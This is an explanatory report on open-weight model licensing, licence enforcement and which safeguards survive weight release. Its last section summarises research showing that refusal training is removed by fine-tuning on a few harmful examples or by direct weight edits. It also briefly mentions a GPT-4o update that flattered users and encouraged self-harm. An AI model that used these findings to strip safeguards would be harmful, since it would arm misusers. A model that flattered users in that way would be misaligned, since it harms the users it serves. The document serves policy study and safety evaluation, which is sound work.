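# Open-source language model licensing and its security risks

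## Open-source, open-weight and closed models

A large language model is a computer program that writes text by repeatedly predicting the next word fragment. Its developer trains it on a large body of text, which produces the weights, the numbers that determine how the model responds to any input. Some developers keep the weights private and sell access to the model. Others publish them, usually under licences that let anyone download, run and alter the model. Most people call the published models "open source", but "open-weight" is more exact because few meet the formal definition of open source.

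Critics of publishing model weights include Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025). Their paper for the Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank, *Beyond the Binary*, argues that developers of advanced models should demonstrate safety before they publish, because nobody can recall published weights and users can get round the protections built into them. Advocates include the Open Source Initiative, a nonprofit that maintains the definition of open-source software, and Mozilla, the maker of the Firefox browser. Mozilla's report *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) presents open models as the way to stop a few companies owning the technology. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) accept much of both arguments in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, which they wrote for Concordia AI, an AI safety organisation, together with Z.ai, a Chinese company that publishes the weights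 of its own leading models.

### Running and altering a downloaded model

A working model consists of an architecture (the plan of the calculations), the weights (the numbers used in those calculations), and a fairly short program that carries the calculations out. The architecture and program are cheap to copy or rewrite. Most of the money goes into producing the weights, because training them can occupy thousands of specialised chips for months. Anyone who obtains the weights avoids that expense.

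To run a downloaded model, a person loads the files into free software and types a prompt. This requires no account and, after the download, no internet connection, but the computer must have enough memory. A model with 8 billion weights, stored at two bytes each, fills 16 gigabytes. Storing the weights less precisely, which engineers call quantisation, reduces that to about 4 gigabytes, which fits on an ordinary laptop. By contrast, the biggest Chinese release of each month in the first seven months of 2026 had between 754 billion and 2.78 trillion weights, according to 华尔街见闻's *过去7个月，美国开源模型向中国“抄作业”* (2026), a Chinese financial news site's account of a Hugging Face study. Even at half a byte per weight, the largest of these needs about 1,400 gigabytes, which requires buying or renting a rack of expensive hardware.

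Tse and colleagues conclude that the risk of misuse of the very largest open-weight models comes mainly from well-resourced actors. That is probably right for now, but smaller models are not far behind. Mozilla found that, on a composite index of benchmarks, the best model that can run on one server scored ten points below the overall leader, and the best that fits on a single graphics chip scored twenty-three points below.

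People usually alter a model by fine-tuning it, which means training the finished model further on a smaller set of examples. A hospital might use a few thousand well-written discharge letters. The software repeatedly compares the model's output with the real letters and adjusts the weights slightly to shrink the difference, until the model writes in the hospital's style. This costs a tiny fraction of what the original training did because the model has already learned the language and most of the facts. A common shortcut is to leave the original weights unchanged and train a small add-on file. Both methods produce a derivative model, which its maker can also publish. Most people do so on Hugging Face, the main website for sharing models. Developers there have built more than 170,000 derivatives of Alibaba's Qwen models alone, according to 凤凰网's *Hugging Face最新报告* (2026), a Chinese news report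 on the site's autumn 2026 review.

With a closed model, by contrast, the user sends text to the company's computers and receives an answer. The company can record the exchange, refuse the request, close the account, or change the model overnight for everyone. If it offers fine-tuning, the fine-tuning runs on its own computers, where it can inspect the examples. The developer of an open-weight model gives up these controls. It can publish a corrected version, but Tse and colleagues note that a correction helps only where downstream developers choose to adopt it. They also point out that a developer can open a closed model at any time but can never reverse that decision.

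"Open" and "closed" describe a model's weights, not how people access the model. Many people use open-weight models through a hosted service so that they don't need their own hardware. OpenRouter is a marketplace that passes developers' requests to companies that run the models they want. Its study *State of AI 2026* (2026) reports 131 hosts of open-weight models on the platform. A host can monitor and filter its customers' use much as a closed developer can, but a customer who dislikes the filter can switch hosts or download the weights.

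### Safeguards in the model and around it

Model-level safeguards are trained into a model's weights. For example, a hosted chatbot may refuse to write a text message impersonating the recipient's bank to obtain a card number, because its developer trained the model to decline such requests. The company may also use system-level safeguards, which are separate software around the model, such as a filter that blocks the request before it reaches the model, or a monitor that flags accounts that repeatedly reword the same request so that staff can close them.

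The only safeguard that comes with downloaded weights is the model's training to refuse harmful requests, and fine-tuning can weaken even that. Tse and colleagues add that labelling is lost too. A hosted service can attach a watermark or tag to everything its model produces, but someone running a private copy can skip that step.

### Degrees of release

Tse and colleagues treat openness as a spectrum because several arrangements lie between a closed service and full publication. Four points on this spectrum cover most cases.

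| Form of release | What outsiders get | What the developer keeps | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closed service | Answers, through an app or a programming interface | Weights, training code, data, and control over each use | Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Luna |
| Gated download | Weights, after identifying themselves and accepting terms | Training code, data, and a list of who applied | Meta's Llama models |
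| Published weights | Weights and the code to run them | Training code and data | DeepSeek and Qwen models |
| Full publication | Weights, training code, and the data or a detailed account of it | Little or nothing | OLMo, Pythia |

Requiring people to apply for a model's weights limits access only as much as the developer screens applicants. If anyone who fills in the form gets the files, the model is open-weight for practical purposes. Rejecting most applicants leaves far fewer people with the weights, although any one of them could pass on a copy.

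For security, the most important step in this table is the release of the weights. Publishing the training code and data as well helps science a lot but adds much less to what malicious users can do, since they can already run and fine-tune the finished model. The formal definitions of open source use a different dividing line.

### The two definitions of open source

The older of the Open Source Initiative's two tests applies to software and sets ten conditions for a licence. Two of the conditions in *The Open Source Definition (Annotated)* (2006) bear directly on security. Point 5 says a licence "must not discriminate against any person or group of persons", and point 6 says it must not stop anyone from using the program in a particular "field of endeavor", such as business or genetic research. According to the notes, point 5 is meant to attract the widest range of contributors, and point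 6 is meant mainly to keep commercial users from being shut out. The notes add that a licence may remind users that export control laws exist but may not include the restrictions in its own terms.

Any use restriction, meaning a clause that forbids certain uses or users, therefore disqualifies a model as open source, whether it bars weapons makers, a hostile army or business rivals. The Open Source Initiative applied this rule to Llama 2, which Meta had called open source. *Meta's LLaMa license is not Open Source* objects that the licence limits commercial use for some users and bans certain purposes altogether. It argues that nobody can know in advance what a technology will be good for, and that the Linux kernel ended up in medical devices and rockets because no licence prevented it. Even a clause requiring users to obey the law causes problems where laws conflict or are unjust. This argument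 is persuasive against broad bans, such as Meta's on work with critical infrastructure, but has less force where a developer has tested its model for one specific danger and found it.

Software rules left a gap, because they require the source code in the form a programmer would prefer for making changes, and it was not obvious what that form is for a model. The Open Source AI Definition 1.0, which the Open Source Initiative published in October 2024, is its answer. An open-source AI system must come with the freedom to use, study, modify and share it for any purpose, and with three things that make those freedoms usable:

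- the weights and other parameters;
- the complete code used to train and run the system;
- "data information", detailed enough for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system.

The same applies to anyone who wants to call the weights alone open source. The freedom to modify expressly includes changing the system's output, so it covers removing a model's refusals. The definition has no safety requirements; the Initiative regards responsible development and regulation as a separate discussion.

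Most models called "open source" do not meet the Open Source Initiative's requirements for data and training code, however permissive the licence on their weights. When volunteers tested models against the Initiative's definition, Pythia, OLMo, Amber, CrystalCoder and Google's T5 passed, while Llama 2, Grok, Phi-2 and Mixtral did not, according to its *Answers to Frequently Asked Questions*. BLOOM, Starcoder2 and Falcon would probably have passed with different legal terms. The Initiative does not treat these results as certifications, and the models are now old, but the situation has not improved. In August 2026 Mozilla, which had endorsed the definition, reviewed sixteen notable open releases and found that none supplied the required data information. Özcan and colleagues mention competition and privacy as reasons developers withhold such information.

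Gabriel Toscano of Duke University collected records of about 20,000 models on Hugging Face and reported in a talk that nearly 60% of those labelled "open" had no licence (Open Source Initiative, *State of the Source at ATO 2025*, 2025).

Some people in the open-source movement think the Open Source Initiative's definition of open-source AI asks too little. Developers must share the training data they legally can and say where to get any other data that is obtainable, but they need only describe data that cannot be shared, such as medical records. The critics want all the data released because, they argue, nobody can fully reproduce a model or check it for security without it. The two sides disagree about whether training data is to a model what source code is to a program. The Initiative says it is not, because people who modify a trained model start from the weights and do not necessarily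 go back to the original data. It adds that a stricter rule would confine open-source AI to a tiny niche, since privacy and copyright law often allow developers to train on data but not to share it. The Initiative's argument about weights holds up for modifying models, but it is weaker on the freedom to study them, because an outsider has no good way to check a description against data that only the developer has seen.

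### Who publishes weights, and who uses them

At the end of 2026, most of the leading open-weight developers are Chinese: DeepSeek, Alibaba (Qwen), Z.ai (GLM), Moonshot AI (Kimi), MiniMax and Tencent. American developers include Nvidia (Nemotron), Thinking Machines Lab (Inkling), Google (Gemma) and Meta (Llama), and the best known in Europe is the French company Mistral AI. Several firms have both open-weight and closed models. OpenAI, for example, has published the weights of its GPT-OSS models but keeps its GPT-6 models closed.

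OpenRouter measures model use by counting tokens, the word fragments that models take in and put out. Open-weight models handled 31% of its tokens in the first week of December 2025 and 78% in the week of 23 November 2026. Seven of the ten most-used open-weight developers on the platform are in China and account for 83% of open-weight tokens, according to a Chinese news report on the same study, 凤凰网's *OpenRouter年度报告* (2026).

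Closed models still accounted for nearly three-quarters of spending on OpenRouter. Its customers are developers who shop around between models, so its figures leave out the many people who talk to ChatGPT or Claude directly. In November, 79% of tokens came from automated agents, which feed the same documents back into a model dozens of times, and this repetition favours cheap models.

Other measures show the same pattern, but less strongly. In a developer survey by Mozilla and the research firm SlashData, 79% of respondents used open models, 71% used closed ones, and half used both. *Who Uses Open-Weight Models?* (2026) found that 44% of research papers from 2026 that relied on a single model family used an open-weight one, and about half of those used Qwen.

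*The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) has the fullest count of downloads, covering about 1,500 language models on Hugging Face. Chinese models overtook American ones in the summer of 2025. By March 2026, Chinese models had 1.15 billion downloads, American models 723 million and European models 163 million. Qwen alone had 942 million. Lambert and Brand acknowledge that downloads are a poor measure of the number of users. Automated software downloads the same small model repeatedly, while a company that downloads a large model once and serves it to a million customers adds only one download to the count.

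About three-quarters of the downloads that Lambert and Brand tracked were of models with fewer than 10 billion weights. Models above 100 billion weights account for 1% of all downloads to date on Hugging Face, 华尔街见闻 reports, though that total covers everything whose size is known, including many small programs that only sort or label text. These few large models come closest to the best closed models, matching their scores on some benchmarks two to five months later, according to an estimate in Hugging Face's autumn review. Other organisations also build on them. Most of the open-weight models above 100 billion weights that American organisations released in the first seven months of 2026 were Chinese models that they had fine-tuned, compressed or adapted to different chips.

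## What model licences allow, forbid and can enforce

Anyone who adapts and republishes a downloaded model relies on its licence, in which the developer sets out what others may do with the weights. A licence could reduce misuse by forbidding it, but most of the leading open-weight models now have licences that list no forbidden uses, and developers have little means of enforcing the lists that do exist.

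### The main families of licence

The MIT licence, which the Massachusetts Institute of Technology wrote for software in the 1980s, lets anyone use, copy, change, share and sell the work, provided that they keep the copyright notice and licence text with every copy. Apache 2.0 gives similar permissions and also licenses the contributors' patents on the work to users. It ends that patent licence for anyone who sues claiming that the work infringes a patent, and it requires people to mark the files they change. Both licences give a weapons maker the same permissions as a hospital. According to *The End of the Foundation Model Era* (2026), OpenAI's release of its GPT-OSS models under Apache 2.0 in August 2025 meant that the US government could run them on classified computers cut off from the internet without negotiating a usage policy.

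Other licences grant similar freedoms but add conditions. The table compares MIT and Apache with Meta's Llama licences, the Responsible AI Licences (RAIL), and Moonshot AI's July 2026 licence for Kimi K3.

| Licence | Forbidden uses | Terms for large companies | Training other models | Duties when sharing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIT, Apache 2.0 | None | None | Allowed | Keep the notices |
| Llama 2 and 3 | A long list, including military use | Those with over 700 million monthly users must ask Meta | Forbidden, except for Llama derivatives | Keep Meta's notice |
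| Llama 3.1 and later | A similar list | The same | Allowed, if the new model's name begins with "Llama" | Keep Meta's notice |
| RAIL | A list that varies by licence | None | Allowed | Impose the same list on the next user |
| Kimi K3 | Unlawful use only | Model hosts with over $20 million in yearly revenue need an agreement | Allowed | Keep the notice |

The first LLaMA, released in February 2023, was for research only, and Llama 2 allowed commercial use that July, according to SK Telecom's *Llama 2 Community License Guide*. However, any company whose products had more than 700 million users in the month before Llama 2's release had to ask Meta for a separate licence. Fortune (2023) read this as a move to lock out rivals, and mentioned ByteDance, the owner of TikTok. Because the threshold applies only to that month, a start-up that passes 700 million monthly users later needs no new permission.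 Meta's *Llama 4 Community License Agreement* has the same threshold with a new date.

A separate acceptable-use policy lists the forbidden uses, and the licence makes it binding. ScanCode LicenseDB, a public catalogue of licence texts, reproduces the Llama 4 version, which bans spam, fake reviews, impersonation and passing off the model's output as human work, among many other things. Researchers and government agencies can ask Meta for exceptions, which it considers case by case.

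Meta's licence for Llama 2 barred people from using the model or its output "to improve any other large language model", a restriction that had nothing to do with safety. Read literally, it stopped a safety researcher from using Llama 2 to label the internal features of a competitor's model, if the labels led to improvements. Meta dropped this clause with Llama 3.1, and from that version onwards people may train other models on Llama's output if they credit Meta in the new model's name. Kyle Mitchell, a lawyer, compares the old and new terms line by line in *Llama 3 versus LLama 3.1 License Terms* (2024). Meta has since added other limits, such as withholding the rights to Llama 4's image-reading models from individuals and companies based in the European Union.

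RAIL licences come from researchers who wanted to share models freely while keeping some say over their use. The best-known examples are the licences for Stable Diffusion, an image generator, and BLOOM, a language model. Stable Diffusion's licence forbids using the model to harass people, spread false information in order to harm someone, or give medical advice. Anyone who shares a derivative must hold the next user to the same restrictions. DeepSeek's early model licence used much of this wording and added a ban on military use "in any way".

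In July 2025, Moonshot AI released Kimi K2 under the MIT licence with an added requirement that any product with more than 100 million monthly users or $20 million in monthly revenue display the model's name. ScanCode LicenseDB's *Moonshot AI Modified MIT 2025* still classes that licence as permissive. For K3, Moonshot AI kept the naming rule and added one for businesses that sell access to language models. If such a business and its affiliates take in more than $20 million over any twelve months, including revenue unrelated to K3 or AI, the business must sign an agreement with Moonshot before using K3 for any commercial purpose. Interconnected, a technology blog, calls the threshold "comically low" because almost every cloud platform that resells models exceeds it. Any company may still use K3 internally or buy access from one of Moonshot's certified partners.

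The K3 licence requires users to obey the law but otherwise allows them to use the model for any purpose. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) credits Moonshot for calling the model "open weight" and never "open source". Hosting companies may set stricter terms for their customers than those that apply to people who download the weights. Databricks, which hosts Kimi models, forbids its customers to use them or their output to build a competing model.

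### The move to MIT and Apache

DeepSeek dropped its custom terms for its main models in January 2025, when it released R1 under the MIT licence. Alibaba's Qwen licence had required companies with more than 100 million monthly users to ask permission, but Alibaba released the Qwen3 family under Apache 2.0 in April 2025. Z.ai, which had also used custom terms, chose MIT for GLM-4.5 in July. Google kept a prohibited-use policy on its Gemma models until 2026, when it released Gemma 4 under Apache 2.0.

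Competition probably explains much of the shift to permissive licences. A company choosing between two similar models will prefer the one its lawyers can approve quickly, and EU law relaxes some duties for models under a genuinely open licence. The shift matters for security because several of the strongest open-weight models have lost use restrictions. DeepSeek's ban on military use, for example, does not apply to R1.

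Among the much larger number of models by smaller developers, the most common licence is none at all, as Gabriel Toscano's Hugging Face sample showed. The licences that he did find, as shares of the whole sample in autumn 2025, included:

- Apache 2.0: 23%
- MIT: 5%
- the various Llama licences: about 3%
- the main RAIL licence for image models: about half of one percent.

A missing licence does not make a model free to use. If copyright covers the weights, people need permission to copy them, so a careful company would avoid unlicensed models, though the lack of a licence would not deter a criminal. Toscano also noticed that large developers tended to release their older and smaller models under standard licences and their flagships under custom terms.

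Kimi K3 fits that older habit, and Moonshot is not the only developer following it. BestHub, a website for developers, says MiniMax's new terms for M2.7 keep personal, research and self-hosted use free. It attributes the new terms to a price war in which Chinese cloud companies sold cheap access to models that others had paid to train. Stanford HAI, the university's institute for human-centred AI, considers it uncertain whether Chinese developers' business models are viable in the long term, so more of them may add similar restrictions. These restrictions protect revenue because they would stop a cloud company from reselling the model without paying, but they add no protection against someone who uses it to write malware.

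### What enforcement requires

To stop misuse through a licence, a developer needs a legal right that covers the weights, evidence of a breach, a defendant it can identify, and a remedy that works. Peter Henderson, a computer scientist at Princeton, and Mark Lemley, a law professor at Stanford, examined the legal questions under US law in *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* (2024) and concluded that most of these terms are probably unenforceable.

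Copyright would be the most useful right for enforcing a licence, because it binds people who never agreed to the licence. A software licence permits copying on certain conditions, and anyone who breaks them loses that permission, so their copying becomes an infringement. An American appeals court accepted in 2008 that open-source licences can work this way. That requires copyright to protect the weights, though, and Henderson and Lemley doubt that it does. American copyright protects what a human author creates. Engineers choose the training data and the method, but an automated process sets each of the billions of numbers. Copyright also excludes procedures and methods of operation, and weights can fairly be described that way, since they turn an input into an output.

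There is an obvious objection. Courts do protect compiled software, which is also a long string of numbers that no person wrote directly. Henderson and Lemley reply that a compiler translates code that a programmer did write, while training has no human-written original to translate. They consider several other routes and find problems with each:

- The developer could claim copyright in its selection of training data, but scraping whatever is available takes little creativity.
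- It could rely on the program that runs the model, which probably is protected, but users can replace that program with another.
- It could argue that the weights contain copies of works it owns. That would support the authors who are suing AI companies on the ground that models contain copies of *their* works.

No court had settled the question when Henderson and Lemley wrote, and a judge could give the engineers' choices more weight than they do. Still, their argument seems strong enough that a safety policy should not depend on winning such a case.

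Contracts don't depend on copyright, but they bind only the people who made them. Meta asks people to click "accept" before they download Llama from its official page, but someone who finds the same file elsewhere may never see the terms. Even a person who clicked might have a defence, because federal copyright law can override, or pre-empt, state contract law where a contract recreates a control over copying that Congress chose not to give. American courts disagree about how far pre-emption goes. In 1996 the Seventh Circuit enforced a mass-market licence that barred commercial use of a database. In 2022 the Second Circuit held that copyright law pre-empted a claim by the lyrics website Genius that Google had breached its terms by copying its transcriptions of songs, which Genius did not own.

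Courts are more likely to enforce bans on harmful uses than bans on competition. A clause against impersonating real people, for instance, protects privacy and has little to do with copying. Henderson and Lemley think some courts could uphold narrow, specific clauses like this.

Anti-hacking law probably offers developers little help in enforcing model licences. Since the US Supreme Court's 2021 decision in Van Buren v. United States, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act has covered people who enter parts of a computer system that are off limits to them, but not people who misuse material they obtained lawfully. Someone who fine-tunes a downloaded model to remove its refusals already has the whole model, so they don't need to enter any off-limits part of a system.

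Even if a court accepts the contract, the developer still has to discover the breach. A model on a private computer sends no record to its developer, and a fraudulent email doesn't show which model wrote it. In practice, developers learn of misuse when the user publicises it or the police find it. The user may also be anonymous or live in a country whose courts won't help.

Remedies are weak as well. Meta's losses are hard to calculate when a stranger uses Llama to defraud a pensioner, and withdrawing a licence does not delete the user's copy of the model. This limits California's AI Transparency Act, which requires developers to make their licensees keep the hidden labels that mark AI-generated content, and to revoke the licence within 96 hours of learning that a licensee has disabled them. A developer that hosts the model can close the licensee's account, but a licensee who has downloaded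 the weights can keep running the model as before.

As of late 2024, Henderson and Lemley knew of no developer that had sued over a responsible-use clause, although many people were openly breaking Stable Diffusion's terms to make sexual images of others without consent. San Francisco's City Attorney did sue the owners of websites that used altered open models for this purpose, but relied on a state law against unfair business practices rather than the licence. Henderson and Lemley would prefer more enforcement of this kind, with legislatures banning the harmful conduct itself so that elected bodies, not companies, decide what to forbid. They suggest that developers are reluctant to sue because companies that train models on other people's websites, sometimes against those sites' terms, could lose more than they gain from a ruling that such terms are binding.

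Commercial clauses are easier to enforce. A cloud company that sells access to Kimi K3 has to advertise the service, has assets, and could owe a sum that a court can estimate. Promises to pay also tend to survive pre-emption, although Henderson and Lemley consider outright bans on competition the weakest clauses of all. They expect developers to enforce their commercial terms long before the terms that protect the public.

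### How restrictions disappear from derivative models

Suppose a developer bans military use of its model. Someone fine-tunes the model and publishes the result with the ban attached, as the licence requires. A second person merges the fine-tuned model's weights with those of an Apache-licensed model and leaves the licence field blank. A third person compresses the merged model and uploads it again. A fourth person downloads it, gets most of the original model's abilities and sees no ban. This person never agreed to the ban, which matters if its only legal basis was a contract.

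Xu, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *A governance horizon for ethical-use constraints in open-weight AI models*, measured how quickly restrictions vanish in this way. They collected the public records of 2.14 million model repositories on Hugging Face in October 2025 and reconstructed about a million links between models and their parents. They used a program to search the licence texts for prohibitions tied to harms such as surveillance, malware and military use. On a test set of 200 licences with checked labels, 96% of the licences the program flagged had such restrictions, and it flagged 91% of those that had them. Xu and colleagues then followed 133,812 descendants of 1,916 original models with restrictions, for up to ten steps.

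The share of descendant models with a visible restriction halved every 1.31 steps, where a step is one round of fine-tuning, merging or compression. Each step removed about two-fifths of the remaining restrictions, so only about a fifth would remain after three steps. The Llama, Mistral and Qwen families all showed large losses.

Xu and colleagues also tested whether an outsider could work out from public records which rules apply to a model. A model fails the test if it has no recognisable licence, if an ancestor has none, or if it merges restricted and unrestricted parents with too little evidence to reconcile them. Only 38% of direct descendants passed. The share rose above half at some of the next three steps of descent, then fell to 26% at the sixth and 9% at the seventh. Xu and colleagues call the seventh step the "governance horizon" because the share first drops below 20% there.

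The phrase makes the situation sound better than it is. Outsiders can't tell which rules apply to 62% of the models one step from the original, and most derivatives are only a few steps from it. If the cut-off were 40% instead of 20%, the horizon would fall at the first step.

Carelessness seems to cause more of this than deliberate evasion. People rarely gave a merged model a standard permissive licence when any of its parents was restricted. They did so in 6.6% of merges that combined restricted and unrestricted models, and in 4.5% of those where every parent was restricted. *When Model Release Meets Model Reuse* (2026), a survey of people who publish and use models on Hugging Face, attributes how rarely people trace models to poor documentation, not to lack of interest. Missing links from derivatives back to their parents were reported by 36% of publishers and 22% of users.

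Ordinary software seems to preserve licence restrictions better over long chains. Xu and colleagues examined packages on PyPI, the main public library of Python software, and scored each licence from 0 (permissive) to 1 (a strict licence such as the GPL, which requires derivatives to stay open). Along chains starting from strict packages, the average score fell to 0.53 after one step and 0.42 after two, then roughly levelled off. The comparison with models is loose, because these scores measure how strict a licence is, while the Hugging Face figures measure whether any restriction is visible. The loss at the first step is also about as large as it is for models. A plausible reason for the difference at later steps is that a Python package has a machine-readable list of its dependencies, each of which normally keeps its own licence. By contrast, a fine-tuned model replaces its parent, and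 its new maker writes the description.

Hugging Face could fix part of the problem by changing its rules. Xu and colleagues simulated a policy under which a model with no licence inherits the strictest one among its ancestors. Applying it to half of the unlicensed models had almost no effect on the horizon, because many chains have no known licence anywhere upstream. Requiring every model to declare a licence, with "restricted" as the default, worked better. It moved the horizon to between eight and nine steps on average when applied to half of the unlicensed models, and to about twenty steps when applied to three-quarters. Some of this gain is artificial, because the default places restrictions on models whose developers may never have wanted any.

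Xu and colleagues prefer records that travel with the model, such as a cryptographic signature in the weights, or a platform-run register of derivatives. They acknowledge that these tools are at an early stage, and point out that a restriction may remain legally binding after its public traces are gone. Better records would help honest users learn the rules but would not slow down anyone who intends to ignore them.

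### The LLaMA leak and the Chinese military

Meta released the first LLaMA in February 2023 to researchers who applied for it. Within about a week, someone posted the weights on 4chan, an anonymous message board, as a file-sharing download. In March, Meta sent takedown notices under the Digital Millennium Copyright Act to websites that hosted copies. Henderson and Lemley recount that it eventually gave up because the copies kept multiplying and some recipients contested the notices. Whoever leaked the weights had presumably broken an agreement with Meta, but the people who downloaded them had never made one. Meta also had to claim copyright in the weights to send the notices, and Henderson and Lemley doubt it had any.

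In the other case, the ban was clear from the start. In November 2024 Reuters reported that Chinese researchers had built a military chatbot, ChatBIT, on an early Llama model with 13 billion weights. Reuters had found a June 2024 paper by six researchers at three institutions, two of them part of the Academy of Military Science, the Chinese army's leading research body. The researchers had fine-tuned the model to process intelligence and answer questions on military subjects. Meta told Reuters that the use was unauthorised and broke its acceptable-use policy.

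Meta could do little more than object, because it had no user account to close. The use came to light because the researchers published it. The case is much weaker as evidence that Llama helped the Chinese army. The paper did not make clear whether anyone had put ChatBIT into service, and Meta argued that one outdated American model was irrelevant beside China's own spending on AI. Chinese developers have since published far stronger models of their own.

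### What restrictions still achieve

A few days after the Reuters report, Meta announced an exception to the same military ban that would let American national-security agencies and their contractors use Llama. A large contractor needs such permission because its lawyers read licences and its customers could object to a breach. Henderson and Lemley accept that terms can influence companies this way even if a court might not uphold them, since few firms want to pay for a lawsuit to find out. They also cite research by the legal scholar Tess Wilkinson-Ryan, who found that people feel obliged to keep to a contract even when it is legally unenforceable.

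Kimi K3 may be another example. Willison noted on the day of its release that seven companies were offering the model through OpenRouter, most of them at the same price as Moonshot. We would expect matching prices if the hosts had signed agreements, but the prices alone don't prove that they did.

Licence restrictions can also set norms. In *When Model Release Meets Model Reuse*, 80% of model publishers and 61% of model users considered governance mechanisms important when deciding whether to reuse a model. A licence can also forbid conduct that a government cannot. The US Constitution protects much hate speech and political falsehood from legal bans, but a private developer can refuse to license its model for either.

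Hosting platforms provide the most practical form of enforcement. If a derivative breaks its parent model's licence, Hugging Face can remove the page without a court order, and a company that runs the model for others can close the offender's account. These steps make the model harder to find and may keep it away from casual users, but they don't affect copies that people have already downloaded. The platform also has to know which licence applies, and the records often don't show this. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) proposes better documentation and terms for platforms and developers, but treats technical detection, enforcement and law as necessary additions.

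Despite these benefits, licence restrictions can hinder research. Llama 3.2's terms forbid people to remove the model's safety measures, with no exception for finding weaknesses. Henderson and Lemley warn that such clauses deter honest researchers without stopping malicious users. A university is likely to take the clause seriously, whereas a criminal can download the weights and remove the safeguards in private.

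## Which safeguards survive the release of weights

Someone who ignores a model's licence still has to get past the safeguards its developer built. Once the weights are downloaded, the only safeguard left is usually the model's training to refuse harmful requests, which researchers have repeatedly removed for a few hundred dollars or less. In published tests, the most durable safeguard has been keeping hazardous text out of the training data, so that the model never learns the information in it. Even that fails when a user can supply the missing information.

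### What happens to each control

| Control | In a closed service | Once the weights are public |
|---|---|---|
| Monitoring | The developer can record requests and look for misuse | The developer cannot see what happens on other people's computers |
| Filters | Software around the model blocks dangerous requests and answers | Users can run the model without the filter |
| Identity checks and bans | The developer can turn customers away or close their accounts | Nobody needs an account |
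| Patches | The developer changes the model for everyone at once | Each user decides whether to switch to the new version |
| Withdrawal | The developer can switch the model off | Existing copies keep working |
| Refusals | Users cannot alter the weights directly | Users can remove the refusals by altering the weights |
| Missing knowledge | The model cannot reveal what it never learned | The same, until someone teaches the model or gives it the information |

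Alibaba, IBM and Nvidia publish filters that people can run alongside their open-weight models. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) considers such tools valuable but points out that anyone who has the model can trivially disable them. A fraudster has no reason to keep the filter on, unlike a bank that runs a customer chatbot.

Monitoring is the hardest control to replace, and losing it makes it difficult to tell how much harm a model does. Researchers are working on partial substitutes. Some hide a watermark in the weights so that an investigator can recognise the model later, while others compare the weights of two models to work out whether one descends from the other. Casper and colleagues report that ordinary changes such as fine-tuning, merging or compression can make current watermarks undetectable, and that tracing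 the ancestry of every model on Hugging Face would take millions of comparisons. Even if these tools worked perfectly, they would only identify a model, not reveal what someone typed into it.

### Why nobody can take a release back

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, one of the models behind ChatGPT. Outside evaluators found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, and OpenAI restored the previous version. Casper and colleagues contrast this with OpenAI's larger GPT-OSS model, which people were downloading more than 3 million times a month. If a similar fault had been found in that model, OpenAI could not have undone the release.

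Recalling a model would mean finding and deleting every copy, including those on disconnected drives. Meta could not do this even for the first LLaMA, which it had never meant to publish.

A developer therefore has to judge what people might do with the model both on the day of release and in later years. Casper and colleagues warn that a little extra training, or letting a model reason for longer, can raise its abilities well above those its developer advertised. If someone discovers such an improvement a year after release, a closed developer can respond by tightening its filters, which an open-weight developer cannot do. However, an old model matters less once stronger ones are freely available, and few people today would choose the 2023 LLaMA for any purpose, harmful or not.

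### Why refusals come off so easily

A language model gets most of its knowledge from pretraining, in which it learns to predict trillions of words of text. The developer then trains it to refuse certain requests, using examples of what it should decline, in a much shorter stage. This stage changes how the model responds to a dangerous question but leaves most of its knowledge of the subject in place. Undoing the refusals therefore takes far less training than teaching the model chemistry.

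Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, measured how few harmful examples are needed to undo a chat model's safety training. They fine-tuned two models of the time, the closed GPT-3.5 Turbo (through OpenAI's fine-tuning service) and an open-weight Llama 2 with 7 billion weights. They then gave each model 330 requests that Meta's and OpenAI's policies prohibit, and used GPT-4 to score the answers for harmfulness. Before fine-tuning, 1.8% of GPT-3.5 Turbo's answers and 0.3% of Llama 2's got the worst score. After fine-tuning on ten harmful examples, the figures were 88.8% and 50.0%. With a hundred examples, they were 91.8% and 80.0%. Undoing GPT-3.5 Turbo's safety training cost less than $0.20, although the developers had used thousands or even millions of examples to make the models safe.

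Fine-tuning on harmless data also weakened refusals. When Qi and colleagues fine-tuned models on Alpaca, a popular set of everyday instructions, the share of answers rated most harmful rose from 5.5% to 31.8% for GPT-3.5 Turbo and from 0.3% to 16.1% for Llama 2. A hospital that fine-tunes a model on discharge letters could therefore weaken the model's refusals without intending to or noticing. If it publishes the model, other people get the weaker version.

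These tests measured how willing a model was to answer, but a willing model can still give wrong answers. *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues, 2025), from the AI safety nonprofit FAR.AI, measured both willingness and knowledge. It tested Llama 3 models with 1 billion to 405 billion weights and Qwen 2.5 models with 0.5 billion to 72 billion. The researchers removed the models' refusals in two ways, by fine-tuning on 51 examples and by editing the weights directly, which needs no training. Most of the original models complied with fewer than 5% of dangerous requests, while the altered ones complied with up to 95%.

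The Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP) tests knowledge with multiple-choice questions that are harmless in themselves but that usually only someone who knows the hazardous subject can answer. On the biology questions, the smallest Llama model scored about 55% and the largest about 85%. Removing the refusals did not significantly change these scores. Fine-tuning lowered the models' accuracy on ordinary trivia questions by 10 to 30 percentage points, with smaller drops for the larger models, but the direct edit had almost no such effect.

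Dombrowski and colleagues multiplied the two measures to estimate what they call effective dangerous capability. A model that answers 85% of the knowledge questions correctly and complies with 95% of dangerous requests would score 0.81. The same model with its refusals intact, complying with 5%, would score 0.04. The difference between the two scores is the "safety gap", which grew with model size in both families. Refusals kept most of the original models below 0.05 at every size, but larger models answered more of the knowledge questions correctly. A developer that tests a large model only with its refusals intact will therefore underestimate the dangerous capability it is releasing.

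The score is crude. Each question has four possible answers, so a model that knew nothing and refused nothing would still score about 0.25, but correcting for guesses would make the growth with model size steeper. A more serious limit is that a model that can pick the right answer from four may still be unable to help someone carry out an attack, and Dombrowski and colleagues call their score only a proxy.

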